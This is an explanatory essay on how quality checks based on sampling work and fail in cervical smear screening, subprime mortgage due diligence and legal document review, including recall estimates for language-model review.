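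| Study | Found by brief look at all | Found by full recheck of about 10% | Finds per hour, brief look compared with recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amaral and colleagues | 62 | 6 | about 5 times as many |
| Tavares and colleagues | 132 | 7 | about 9 times as many |
| Utagawa and colleagues | 77 | 22 | about 0.8 times as many |

Tavares and colleagues compared the time directly and found that the brief look took twice as long in total as the 10% recheck. For the other two studies, the last column is an estimate that assumes six minutes per full reading and includes full readings of all the slides that the brief look flagged. For Amaral and colleagues, who used a stopwatch, the estimate uses one minute per brief look. Utagawa and colleagues also set a 60-second limit, but each review took 1.5 to 4.25 minutes including changing the slide and writing down the result, so the estimate uses 2.75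 minutes.

### How to spend a fixed number of hours

These comparisons bear on any organisation whose errors are rare and individually serious, and whose reviewers have only so many hours. The number of errors they find in an hour is

items examined per hour × share of items that are bad × chance of spotting a bad one

With random selection, the share of bad items is the same for both methods. A shorter look therefore finds more errors per hour if it raises the number of items checked per hour by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of spotting an error.

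In Schenck's pooled figures, whether a brief look at every slide finds more abnormal smears per hour than a full recheck of one in ten depends on how long each look takes. A full recheck of 5,000 slides at six minutes each takes 500 hours and finds 19 abnormal smears, or one every 26 hours. A one-minute look at all 50,000 slides takes 833 hours. About 9% of the slides it flags prove abnormal, so finding 90 abnormal smears means fully rereading about 1,000 slides, which takes another 100 hours. The total is 933 hours, or about ten hours per abnormal smear. A laboratory with only 500 hours could review about 27,000 slides and find about 48 abnormal smears instead of 19. But if each brief look takes three minutes, the rate falls to one every 29 hours, slightly worse than the full recheck.

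A laboratory could instead reread smears from high-risk patients, to raise the share of misread smears among those it rechecks. In the Tavares study, this took as long as briefly reviewing every smear and found a quarter as many misses. Amaral and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which rapid review found 161 abnormal smears, a random 10% recheck found 26 and a recheck of clinically selected cases found 24. High-risk patients have more lesions, but in that comparison the researchers concluded that first readers do not make more mistakes on these patients' slides.

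Laboratories can also combine the methods. At McGill University's health centre in Montreal, a pathologist always reviewed smears from high-risk clinics, while cytotechnologists took a brief look at the routine ones before the normal reading. They prescreened 51,792 routine smears this way in 16 months, according to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*.

### Objections to the quick look

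Rapid review is tiring, and tired reviewers may miss abnormal smears. *Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening* (Schenck, Ellison and Hanselaar, 2003) pooled six studies in which reviewers looked briefly at smears before the full reading. Reviewers caught 65% of all abnormal smears and 86% of those with high-grade lesions, but they caught fewer as their workload rose. These rates include obvious cases that the full reading would have found anyway, so rapid review probably catches a smaller share of the abnormal smears that a full reading misses.

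Laboratories can limit fatigue by keeping sessions short. In Amaral's study, reviewers looked at no more than 40 slides, first thing in the day, after two months of training. At McGill, most reviewers did sets of about 20. A laboratory with 50,000 negative smears a year has about 200 each working day, which five people can share at 40 each. Large laboratories would find this much harder. Amaral's laboratory processed about 21,000 smears a month, or roughly 1,000 a day, and would need about 25 reviewers at the same limit. Utagawa and colleagues, who favour rapid review, concede that the method may be unrealistic for laboratories with many slides.

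They also describe two benefits of the 10% recheck. It may keep cytotechnologists attentive, and it lets a senior colleague judge how far to trust a newcomer. But as Amaral and colleagues point out, staff who know that someone will look at every slide have at least as much reason to concentrate. Utagawa and colleagues also object on ethical grounds that only a tenth of women benefit from the recheck.

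A more serious weakness of rapid review is that it overestimates the sensitivity of first readers, meaning the share of abnormal smears they catch. British laboratories used it to make this estimate. Suppose first readers find 1,000 abnormal smears and miss 250, a true sensitivity of 80%. If rapid review finds 100 of the misses, the laboratory will calculate 1,000/1,100, or 91%. If its reviewers are careless and find only 50, the figure rises to 95%. Either result would meet the British standard of 2000, which Castanon gives as at least 90%. A random 10% recheck that finds 20 misses implies 200 in all and a sensitivity of 83%, much closer to the true figure. The random recheck is therefore better for measuring errors, although rapid review is better for removing them.

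At least two Welsh laboratories tested their reviewers by mixing known abnormal slides in with the negatives. This works only if the test slides are as hard to read as the abnormal slides that first readers miss. In *Rapid Rescreening of Cervical Smears as a Quality-Control Method*, reviewers recognised 87% of smears that colleagues had already reported as abnormal, but only 67% of the abnormal smears they reviewed before the first reading.

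*Rapid prescreen of cervical liquid-based cytology preparations* reports that laboratories in Europe and Canada used rapid review, but the United States did not accept it.

### When a machine reads first

In Vivo (1996) reported that American regulators had confirmed that laboratories could use one automated system to select slides for quality-control review. Selecting slides this way makes the recheck a targeted sample, which cannot by itself show how many misses remain.

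Wales went further in October 2012 with a system that analyses images of each slide for signs of cancer and its precursors. Staff had to check only about 20% of the samples that the system identified as negative before the laboratory reported them, according to Castanon. The laboratory reported the rest on the system's reading alone. If staff check a random 2,000 of 10,000 such slides and find no misses, then by the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or about 12 misses among the 8,000 unchecked slides. Lawyers have a similar problem when they estimate how many relevant documents their software has discarded.

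A different test has since reduced the need to read slides. In September 2018 Wales began testing samples first for high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), the infection that causes most cervical cancer. A person now examines cells mainly when the virus test is positive. In 2018/19, cell examinations made up only 37.5% of Welsh screening tests, and Wales had merged the work of 13 laboratories into one. Castanon wrote that rapid review and the automated system might both become obsolete once the switch to HPV testing was complete.

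Health services can also look for misses by tracing cervical cancers back to earlier negative smears, whether a person or a machine read the slides. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, matched Polish screening records from 2010 to 2013 with the national cancer registry to find women who had developed cervical cancer within 42 months of a negative smear. They mixed each of these smears with two others to disguise it, and had three pathologists reread them all independently. Such an audit covers the most harmful misses without relying on a sample. But its results come years too late for the patients, and it overlooks missed lesions that a later test caught in time.

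Even expert review found no abnormal cells in some of the Polish smears. In an older study that Amaral and colleagues cite, 62% of false negatives came from how the clinician collected the cells and 38% from how the laboratory read them. A second reader cannot find abnormal cells that never reached the slide, whether she looks for one minute or six.

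## Subprime mortgages: how the share of loans checked fell

When Wall Street banks bought mortgages in the 2000s, they had to negotiate with the seller over how many loans they could check, and the share they checked fell. Many of these were subprime loans, made to borrowers with weak credit records. A bank would pool thousands of them and sell investors securities that paid out as the borrowers repaid. If borrowers stopped paying, the investors bore most of the loss.

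Much of the evidence comes from a hearing that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) held on 23 September 2010. Congress had set up the commission to examine the causes of the crisis. Mehta reproduces the transcript in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*. The witnesses were Vicki Beal, a senior vice president of the loan-checking firm Clayton Holdings; Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president; and Kurt Eggert, a law professor who had written about securitisation.

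### Who checked the loans

Lenders were supposed to check their own loans first. At New Century, once the second-largest subprime lender, quality-assurance staff reported severe errors. According to *All In*, a chapter of the FCIC's final report, a senior executive recommended removing their results from the tools that tracked loan performance, and the company later dissolved their department. Rating agencies graded the finished securities but did not review individual mortgages. The SEC did not review the documents that described each new security to investors.

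The bank that bought the loans was therefore the main outside check. Some banks did this checking, which the industry calls due diligence, with small teams of their own. Morgan Stanley's head of due diligence had between two and five people reporting to him. Other banks hired a firm such as Clayton. Johnson estimated that only 20% of securitisations came from banks that had bought the loans from other lenders, and that Clayton did 50% to 70% of the due diligence on those. By his figures, Clayton's work covered 10% to 14% of the whole market.

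### What a reviewer did with a file

According to *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (2010), the client chose which loans Clayton would review. A contract underwriter then compared the documents in each file with the lender's electronic data and checked the loan against the lender's guidelines, any extra conditions from the client, and federal, state and local law. A more experienced underwriter supervised this work, and a quality-control specialist checked that the loan grades were justified.

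There were three basic grades. A loan that met the guidelines was an EV-1. One that fell short but had compensating factors, such as a borrower with substantial cash, was an EV-2. One that fell short without enough compensating factors was an EV-3. The faults behind an EV-3 could be serious, such as an implausible income for the borrower's job, or minor, such as a credit score of 640 where the guidelines required 650.

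The client and the seller received a list of the faults. The seller could supply missing documents or argue for a better grade, and the client could waive a fault and buy the loan. The two then agreed on the price and what to do with the remaining EV-3 loans in a phone call that Clayton generally didn't join. Clayton earned the same fee whatever grade it gave, and usually didn't learn which loans the client had bought.

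This review had two large gaps. A loan graded EV-1 met the lender's rules, but those rules were getting looser, and Beal warned that the grade did not mean the borrower was likely to repay. Clayton also did not confirm that the information in the file was authentic, so its reviewers, like McKesson & Robbins's auditors, could pass a false document that agreed with the other papers.

### What Clayton found

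According to HuffPost, Clayton examined 911,039 mortgages between January 2006 and June 2007. Beal confirmed the main results at the hearing, and the FCIC's figures show what share of the failures clients waived.

| Result | Share of reviewed loans | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Met the guidelines | 54% | 492,000 |
| Fell short but had compensating factors | 18% | 164,000 |
| Failed, but the client waived the failure | 11% | 100,000 |
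| Failed, and the client did not waive it | 17% | 155,000 |

In all, 28% of the loans failed, and clients used waivers to accept 39% of those. Johnson found the 54% alarming and told the Commission that it was a sign of "a quality control issue in the factory".

Beal was more cautious about the waivers. As lenders loosened their guidelines, some banks added stricter conditions of their own, so more loans failed and went back to the bank for another look. At Deutsche Bank, 35% of loans failed and the bank waived in half of those, while at Goldman Sachs 23% failed and the bank waived in 29% of those. But Deutsche Bank had told Clayton to stop passing loans for compensating factors, because it wanted to judge them itself. Beal also said the waivers included loans whose sellers had promised to fix the fault within 30 days.

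A high waiver rate is therefore weak evidence that a bank was careless. The waivers still mattered to investors, because many prospectuses indicated that every loan either met the guidelines or had compensating factors.

### From most loans to one in ten

Johnson recalled that in the 1980s sample sizes "were closer to 50, 100 percent". Beal said in written evidence that the usual sample was 10% to 20% of a pool. When the Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, suggested to her that samples in 2006 and early 2007 were 5% to 10%, she answered that they "were running about 10 percent".

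These figures show a large fall but not exactly when it happened. Johnson was speaking from memory and said he had hired Clayton in the 1980s, although Beal's evidence dates the firm to 1990. He was also describing loans his bank bought to keep, so part of the difference may be that buyers who kept loans checked more of them than buyers who sold them on. Beal's range and her spoken answer are compatible if samples had shrunk to the bottom of the range by 2006. Angelides continued to say 5% to 10%, and neither witness corrected him.

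Some banks did not follow their own rules either. Richard Bowen, who supervised quality checks on loans that Citigroup bought, told the FCIC that the company had a minimum sample size but that it "was usually ignored".

The fall from 50% to 10% did little harm to estimates of a pool's failure rate. A random 10% sample of a 4,000-loan pool contains 400 loans, and if 28% of them fail, the margin of error is about four percentage points. But a buyer can reject only the bad loans that its reviewers see. If 1,120 loans in the pool would fail, a 50% sample will include about 560 of them and a 10% sample about 112.

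### Why buyers agreed to look at less

Sellers of subprime mortgages asked for lower sampling rates, though in other settings the rate can fall without anyone deciding to lower it, because volume outgrows the staff. Eggert told the Commission that lenders made a smaller sample a condition of selling their loans to Wall Street. They also wanted buyers to return fewer of the bad loans they found. A bank that insisted on a large sample risked losing the whole pool to a less demanding competitor.

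Johnson likewise said that between 2000 and 2005 the seller probably had more power than the Wall Street bank, since another bank down the street would pay the same price and take the loans. According to the FCIC, some observers thought that sellers' bargaining power grew as lending became concentrated in fewer firms. It also reports Johnson's view that clients waived in failing loans to keep the lender's business.

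The banks could give way because they expected to pass the losses on. When Johnson bought loans for his own bank, he had to answer to his boss if a borrower stopped paying, so he wanted to know whether each loan was good. By the 2000s, he said, the liability had been "pushed all the way out to the investor". Investors might have resisted if they had known how few loans the bank had checked and how many had failed, but Johnson knew of no prospectus that included Clayton's results. Eggert said that investors who asked for more information were told "take it or leave it". Some declined to buy, while others relied on the credit ratings.

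Rating agencies could have demanded larger samples or better results. Johnson said Clayton offered its system for tracking faults to Standard & Poor's and Fitch in 2006 and to Moody's in 2007. All three liked it, but none adopted it. He thought any agency that adopted it alone would have lost business, because banks would have gone to a less strict one. A bank that wanted a bigger sample faced the same risk of losing business.

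Clayton disputed this part of his evidence. A week after the hearing, it sent the Commission a letter, which HuffPost obtained, calling his testimony "inaccurate". The company said it had never shown client reports or data to a rating agency, had held the meetings only to market its products, and had discussed changes to due diligence only after the market for new securities collapsed in early 2007. It added that, to its knowledge, nothing it had said before then would have led the agencies to change their approach.

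HuffPost pointed out that Johnson had spoken at the hearing only about the tracking system, not about handing over client data. But according to the FCIC's final report, he said he shared some of the company's results. His dates help Clayton a little, since he said he received the 54% figure only in 2007, after the first meetings. Clayton had a reason to distance itself from him, because its clients faced lawsuits over what they had known and some market participants had complained to the company about his testimony. The letter weakens the claim that the agencies saw the figures and ignored them, but it does not address Johnson's explanation of why they turned the product down.

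### Where the buyer was liable

The reviewers also checked the files for breaches of consumer-protection and other lending laws. Buyers took these breaches more seriously than credit problems because they could be liable for them. Johnson said buyers gave them "100 percent attention" and that most clients refused to buy a loan with a compliance problem. If the problem was the borrower's credit, they might negotiate.

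Beal agreed, and added that sellers had improved their regulatory compliance over time. Neither witness gave figures, and a breach of law may be easier to establish than a bad credit decision. Still, the contrast is the best evidence in the hearing that liability changed how buyers responded to findings. A 10% sample could lead lenders to improve when buyers risked liability by ignoring what it found.

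### What happened to the other nine loans in ten

Angelides asked whether a bank that had rejected the loans that failed in its 10% sample then did nothing about the other 90%. Beal answered "Right", and Johnson called that accurate. Their knowledge was limited, since Clayton did not follow loans after its review and Beal had said earlier that she had no information on whether clients sampled the rest. In her written evidence, Beal said that clients occasionally negotiated a larger sample when the first results were bad. Unlike a military buyer, whose rules required him to inspect more after bad results, a bank needed the seller's agreement to do so.

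In *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc. et al* (2014), a federal court in New York found that Nomura had tested samples as it bought more than 50,000 loans in hundreds of pools. Weeks or months later, it drew on both reviewed and unreviewed loans to build its securities. A Justice Department complaint alleges that UBS knew that many of the loans it had not reviewed were probably defective.

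Buyers used the findings to bargain over price. If many sampled loans failed, the bank could offer less for the pool. Eggert contrasted this with the older practice, in which buyers who meant to keep the loans checked them to avoid the bad ones. Johnson agreed that clients used Clayton's work in negotiations but denied that any Wall Street bank had set out to find bad loans so that it could buy cheaply and profit. He said banks began to pay less for such loans only as the number of faults rose.

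A discount compensates the bank for bad loans but leaves them in the pool. If the bank then sells the pool to investors who don't know the results of the checks, those investors take on the risk that the bank was given the discount to cover.

### Offering a rejected loan again

Even a rejected loan could reach investors. Roger Ehrnman, a former compliance and risk manager at the lender Fremont, told the FCIC that the company kept putting a rejected loan into new pools until buyers had rejected it three times. New Century's bankruptcy examiner described a similar practice, and Johnson had heard it called the "three strikes, you're out" rule.

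Suppose that the next buyer checks a random 10% of the new pool. The chance that nobody looks at the rejected loan is 90%, so it gets through nine times in ten. If a reviewer does pick it and fail it again, the buyer may still waive the failure. At the average waiver rate of 39%, its chance of getting through rises to

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.39 = 0.94

Under Fremont's policy, a loan that had been rejected once could be offered for sale twice more. Even without any waivers, it would remain unsold only if both of the next two buyers picked it for checking. If each buyer sampled 10% of loans, the chance of that was 1 in 100.

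| Sampling rate | Rejected loan gets through the next pool | Gets through one of the next two pools |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 80% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The table's figures apply if reviewers reject the loan every time they check it. A targeted sample would probably catch the loan more often, because the fault that got it rejected the first time might draw attention again. A buyer who knew which loans others had rejected could have checked all of them, but the lender had little reason to share that information.

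### Can the failures be projected to nine million loans?

At the hearing, Angelides treated the 911,039 loans as a tenth of a pool of about nine million. If the unsampled loans failed as often as the sampled ones, about 2.3 million would have failed too. Beal accepted his arithmetic. The FCIC's final report says one could reasonably expect the unsampled loans to have many of the same deficiencies "at the same rate".

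Angelides also said that waivers reduced the failures to about a million, or 11%. That was a slip, because 11% is the share that clients waived in, and 17% still failed afterwards. But nobody could reject an unsampled loan, so if the projection holds, buyers took the full 2.3 million bad loans unseen.

The projection is valid only if the samples were random, and many may not have been. Beal stated in written evidence that a client could choose an "adverse" sample, for instance of borrowers with low credit scores, and that Clayton generally did not know whether a sample was random or adverse. The FCIC reports that some banks asked for the loans most likely to be deficient. If half of the reviewed loans came from such targeted samples, and these loans failed at twice the rate of the pools they came from, the failure rate across the pools would be about 19% instead of 28%, and the unsampled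 failures would number about 1.4 million. Nobody knows the real proportions, so these figures only illustrate how much the total could change.

The total number of loans on offer is also uncertain. If clients sampled 20% of their loans, the upper end of Beal's range, the same method gives about one million unsampled failures. HuffPost assumed 5% and estimated as many as five million failures in total. If a lender offered a loan three times, the loan could also appear in three pools, so the nine million loans on offer may have included fewer than nine million distinct mortgages.

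Clayton's letter also asked the Commission not to draw conclusions from comparisons between banks, because its reports were a trial version that did not standardise results across clients. The following month Clayton complained that industry analysts had misinterpreted the published figures, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010). The objection was awkward for Clayton, which had been trying to sell the service behind the reports, but it has some merit. A loan that failed at a strict bank might have passed at a lax one, so even a perfect projection would count breaches of many different rules.

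The individual banks were better able to estimate failures among the unsampled loans, because each knew how it had chosen its sample. If a bank picked 400 loans at random from a pool of 4,000 and 112 failed, it could expect about 1,000 failures among the other 3,600, and be 95% confident that the number lay between about 840 and 1,175. A bank that had chosen the riskiest loans could not make this calculation, but it could have drawn a second, random sample at modest cost. The Commission was therefore right to complain that investors should have seen the results, even though its own estimate for the unsampled loans was unsound.

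### A small random sample with real verification

Robertson (2011) proposed a different check in *So That's Operational Risk!* He was an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, but wrote in his own name. An inspector would draw 100 mortgages at random from each pool. For each one, she would order a new independent appraisal of the home, verify the borrower's income from tax records, and verify debts from a new credit report. She would then test whether the averages matched those in the prospectus.

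One of these averages is the loan-to-value ratio, the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's value. If μ is the average in the prospectus, y the average in the verified sample, s the standard deviation of the sample and n its size, the test statistic is

t = (y − μ) / (s/√n)

A large t means the gap is too big to be due to chance. Honest appraisers often differ by 5% or 10%, but their differences tend to cancel out, whereas inflated appraisals all push the ratio the same way. To be flagged, the verified average would have to exceed the prospectus figure by nearly eight percentage points with ten loans, but by only about 2.4 points with 100.

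Robertson could not reappraise real homes, so he tried the test on data from a 2006 Goldman Sachs security and inserted false appraisals. The test detected the problem when 20% of the homes were worth 20% less than their appraisals, but not when 10% were worth 10% less. It was poor at detecting a few very large errors. When only 10% of the homes had false values, those values had to be 50% too high by his measure before the test could detect them from the average, partly because large errors also increase s.

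Counting the bad appraisals would work much better in that case. If one home in ten has a seriously false value, a random sample of 100 will contain about ten such homes and is almost certain to contain at least one. Robertson's template for reporting results to investors includes a count of serious errors, which may be more useful than the test of averages.

His sample would cover only 2.5% of a pool of 4,000 loans, well below Clayton's 10%. Investors would still learn more from it, because the loans are chosen at random and the inspector looks beyond the file.

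Robertson wanted the rating agencies to do the checking, since banks that issue securities have a conflict of interest and investors cannot get the data. If the agencies did not adopt the check voluntarily, he wanted the SEC to make it a condition of their official recognition. This requirement would remove the problem Johnson described, because no agency could win business by skipping the check.

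### Disclosure without a fixed rate

The reforms that followed relied more on disclosure. Johnson said that all three agencies announced in 2007, after an attorney general became involved, that they would require independent due diligence. In 2010, Beal hoped the SEC would also require issuers to show investors the faults reviewers found. SEC rules adopted in 2011 require issuers of registered asset-backed securities to review the underlying loans and disclose the findings. Further rules in 2014 require outside reviewers' findings to be published.

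Disclosure lets investors object to a small sample, but an issuer can still use one. In 2018 Flagstar Bank put together a $704 million mortgage security after outside reviewers had fully checked only 20% of the loans. Rating agencies disagreed about the sampling rate, which could have set a standard for the market, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Mixed Views on Flagstar's Due Diligence Sampling* (2018).

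### Lenders that sampled too few loans

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the part of the US housing department (HUD) that insures lenders against borrowers' defaults, does set a minimum. A lender with more than 3,500 FHA loans a year must review either 10% of them or a random sample large enough to estimate the defect rate within 2% at 95% confidence. At least 90% of the reviews must take place after closing, when the reviewer obtains a new credit report and verifies the borrower's information again. The lender must also review every loan that falls 60 days behind within the first six payments.

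Two lenders fell well short of this between October 2020 and September 2022, according to the HUD inspector general's *CMG Mortgage, Inc., Did Not Have a Sufficient Quality Control Program* (2025) and *loanDepot.com Did Not Have a Sufficient Quality Control Program* (2025).

| | CMG | loanDepot |
|---|---|---|
| Post-closing reviews required (estimate) | 1,083 | 3,566 |
| Post-closing reviews done | 495 | 2,376 |
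| Loans that both the lender and HUD reviewed | 151 | 538 |
| Serious defects HUD found in those loans | 8 | 68 |
| Of these, defects the lender missed | 4 | 33 |

Both lenders had chosen the statistical option and used the wrong inputs. CMG based its sample on all its mortgages instead of its FHA loans alone. loanDepot assumed a flat defect rate of 5% instead of using the rate in its recent reviews. If the rule means a margin of two percentage points either way, the standard formula requires about 460 reviews a year for a lender with a defect rate of 5%, 860 at 10% and 1,540 at 20%. A lender that assumes a low defect rate can therefore justify checking fewer loans.

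Missed defects also reduce the number of reviews a lender calculates it needs. If a lender's true defect rate is 20% but its reviewers recognise only half the defects, it will record a rate of 10% and calculate that it needs 860 reviews instead of 1,540. The two lenders missed about half of the serious defects that HUD found in the same files. HUD does not choose all the loans it reviews at random, so the proportion may not hold for all the lenders' loans.

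The lenders did not always act on the defects they found. One CMG reviewer discovered that a borrower who claimed to have a job had been unemployed the day before closing. The company's own report called for CMG to correct the defect or report the loan to HUD within 30 days, but CMG did not report it.

CMG admitted that its post-closing sample had been too small and said it had changed its method in August 2023. In its defence, it noted that it had reviewed 670 more FHA loans before closing than the rules required. The inspector general considers post-closing reviews more thorough, but a pre-closing review can stop a bad loan before the borrower receives the money.

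## Legal document review: sampling the pile the software set aside

Investors in mortgage securities seldom learned what the bank's sample had found, but lawyers in an American lawsuit can ask a judge to make the other side disclose its checks of documents. Before a trial, in a stage called discovery, each side can demand papers and e-mails relevant to the dispute, and the other side must search its files and hand them over.

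Lawyers used to review documents by reading every one. They had to find what the opponent was entitled to see and hold back privileged documents, such as confidential advice from a lawyer to a client. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a judge who complained in 1972 that the 17 million pages at issue in a case against IBM weighed 87 tons. According to the finished version of the article, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), opponents rarely questioned the method because everyone understood it and there was no alternative.

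E-mail made it too expensive to read every document in large cases. Ahmadia and colleagues report that a search through 322,524 electronic documents in one Kansas lawsuit cost about $792,000 and yielded about 24,000 to hand over, or $33 for each of those.

### How software took over the reading

Keyword searches were the first shortcut, and lawyers trusted them too much. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, experienced lawyers believed their searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%.

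In the 2010s, vendors began to sell trained classifiers for a process lawyers call technology-assisted review. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns which language goes with each label, then scores the rest of the collection. The lawyers read the documents above a chosen score and leave the rest unread. Outsourcing Law (2012) gives an example in which documents scoring above 50 out of 100 make up 20% of the collection but include 97% of the relevant ones. In a later version, called continuous learning, the software updates its ranking as reviewers work, and they stop when they are finding few relevant documents.

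To use a language model, a lawyer writes a description of what counts as relevant instead of labelling thousands of examples. She tries the description on a small set of documents, rewrites it where the model makes mistakes, tests it on a random sample and then applies it to the whole collection.

### What the courts accepted

Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck gave the first federal approval of trained classifiers in February 2012. Five women were suing the advertising group Publicis, and its American public relations subsidiary wanted to use the software to search its own files. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Peck (2012) called this an acceptable way to search in appropriate cases. He required "appropriate quality control testing" and doubted that a court could approve a stopping point before the lawyers had trained the software and verified its results. The plaintiffs objected, but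 a district judge upheld Peck's orders that April, according to *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

Three years later, Peck (2015) returned to the subject in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A*, a dispute between two mining companies. By then he considered it "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts would let a party use the software on its own documents. He also declined to hold the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human reading.

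The court in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), a case against chicken producers, required a party that used software to review documents to have an expert grade 3,000 randomly chosen documents. It required the same of a party whose lawyers had read everything, so it did not assume that full review was accurate.

Judges have said much less about language models. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) found no legal authority declaring it reasonable to let a language model decide which documents are relevant. In April 2026, McQuillen and McCann wrote in *AI and the evolution of document review and production* that courts had yet to develop standards for judging such a review.

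### Measuring what the software missed

Lawyers use four measures to judge a review. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Precision is the share of the documents it kept that are relevant. Richness is the share of the whole collection that is relevant. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant. An elusion test estimates this share from a random sample of the discarded documents.

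Suppose that software sorts a million documents, keeps 100,000 and discards 900,000. Lawyers read the ones it kept and find 80,000 relevant, so precision is 80%. They then read a random 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. This implies that the software missed about 9,000, and that recall is

80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) = 90%

Another random sample might have contained 10 or 20 relevant documents. At 95% confidence, the elusion rate is between about 0.56% and 1.64%, so the software missed between 5,000 and 14,800 relevant documents. Recall is therefore between 84% and 94%.

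The range widens when relevant documents are scarcer. In each row below, lawyers again start with a million documents, the software keeps a pile with 80% precision, and the lawyers sample 1,500 of the rest.

| Relevant documents kept | Relevant documents in the sample | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 15 | 9,000 | 90% | 84% to 94% |
| 20,000 | 3 | 1,950 | 91% | 78% to 98% |
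| 8,000 | 1 | 660 | 92% | 69% to nearly 100% |

In the last row, the estimate depends on a single relevant document. If the sample had included two, estimated recall would have been 86%. To find 15 again and get a range about as narrow as in the first row, the lawyers would have to read about 22,500 discarded documents.

Recall can also be poor when the elusion rate is low. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, where an early sample suggested that 10,000 were relevant. The review kept 8,500 documents, and a check of 1,500 of the rest found ten relevant ones. Elusion was only 0.67%, but across all the documents set aside, that meant about 3,290 relevant documents had been missed and recall was 67%.

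Their 95% range for that recall is 41% to 83%. The lower end depends on exactly 10,000 documents being relevant, but that figure is an estimate. If lawyers had read the 8,500 and confirmed that about 6,710 were relevant, the same elusion figures would give a range of 53% to 80%.

### How often lawyers disagree

Reading every document would give perfect recall only if lawyers recognised all the relevant ones. In a 2011 study that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack reported that human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. Software-assisted searches of 569,034 e-mails from the same line of research did better, ranging from 87% recall with 67% precision to 69% recall with 88% precision, according to Cormack and Grossman (2026) in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*.

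Some of these misses are differences of opinion. Researchers measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one marks as relevant. In the studies Cormack and Grossman collect, overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. When one expert judged the same documents twice, the overlap between his two sets of judgments was between 0.60 and 0.81. Overlap ignores the many documents that both reviewers mark as irrelevant, so it understates agreement across the whole collection.

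Even so, disagreement between reviewers limits the recall that any review can show. If two lawyers each mark the same number of documents and their overlap is 0.35, each has a recall of only 52% when judged against the other. The *Broiler Chicken* order has an expert grade the sample without seeing the earlier decisions, so the same limit applies there. This helps explain why the order treats a recall estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review.

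### Language models against human teams

Early results for language models were striking, but many came from vendors. *Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 paper by Omrani, Yang and colleagues, reported 96% recall for a language model and about 55% for human reviewers. It was written largely by staff of the software company Relativity. Three of the five people who wrote the 2026 article on testing such reviews, including Ahmadia, also co-wrote *Beyond the Bar*.

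Robert Keeling of the law firm Redgrave had earlier argued in print that human lawyers were superior. In the spring of 2026, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared Relativity's language model with human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a client's past case, and found that the model had 84% recall and 85% precision. It was less consistent at sorting documents by legal issue.

A few months later, the firm published a harder test, which Keeling summarised in *Results Are In* on Relativity's blog. Two reviews covered the same set of about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it bore on whether a company had obeyed federal rules, so a mention of opioids was not enough. One review used the language model. In the other, 24 people worked with a trained classifier that chose what they read next. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000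 documents without seeing either result and found 73 relevant.

| | Language model | Classifier and 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| 95% range for recall | 78% to 94% | 52% to 75% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Human hours | 18 | 1,123 |

The two recall ranges do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But Cormack and Grossman, who reanalysed the data that October, object that Redgrave scored the reviews by different rules. Redgrave counted every relevant document the language model flagged, but for the other review it counted only documents that the classifier selected and a reviewer then marked as relevant.

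When both systems are scored by the same rule, the language model's advantage disappears. If the human reviewers' decisions are final, recall is 64% for the classifier and 59.5% for the language model. If the software's decisions are final, recall is 97% for the classifier and 88% for the language model. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and a party that hands over three-quarters of its files will usually include most of the relevant ones.

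Cormack and Grossman also found that an older type of classifier, trained on only 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, roughly matched the language model. They developed that method, so they have an interest here too. One of their results favours the language model. On its stricter setting, its overlap with the expert was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for their classifier and 0.32 for the human reviewers. The evidence therefore supports using a language model to save labour more strongly than it supports claims of better accuracy. The financial saving is harder to judge because Relativity would not tell them what the model costs to run beyond a basic allowance.

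### The documents that people rejected

The human team in the Redgrave study checked its own work by sampling documents it had set aside. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that this check put recall at 100%, while the expert's random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%.

Of the 73 relevant documents in the expert's sample, the review missed 26. Only two of these were missed because the classifier had not selected them. Human reviewers had read the other 24 and marked them irrelevant, so a sample of the unread pile could not have revealed them. Cameron points out that such mistakes also go back into the software as training examples. Grossman and Cormack (2021) had already warned that when people screen the software's selections, precision rises but recall falls.

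The *Broiler Chicken* order deals with this by sampling three piles separately. The expert grades 500 documents that the review marked as relevant, 500 that a person read and rejected, and 2,000 that nobody read. Each result is then scaled up to the size of its pile. Suppose the samples from a collection of a million documents give these results.

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
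|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 400 | 80,000 |
| Read and rejected | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Never read | 850,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 8,500 |

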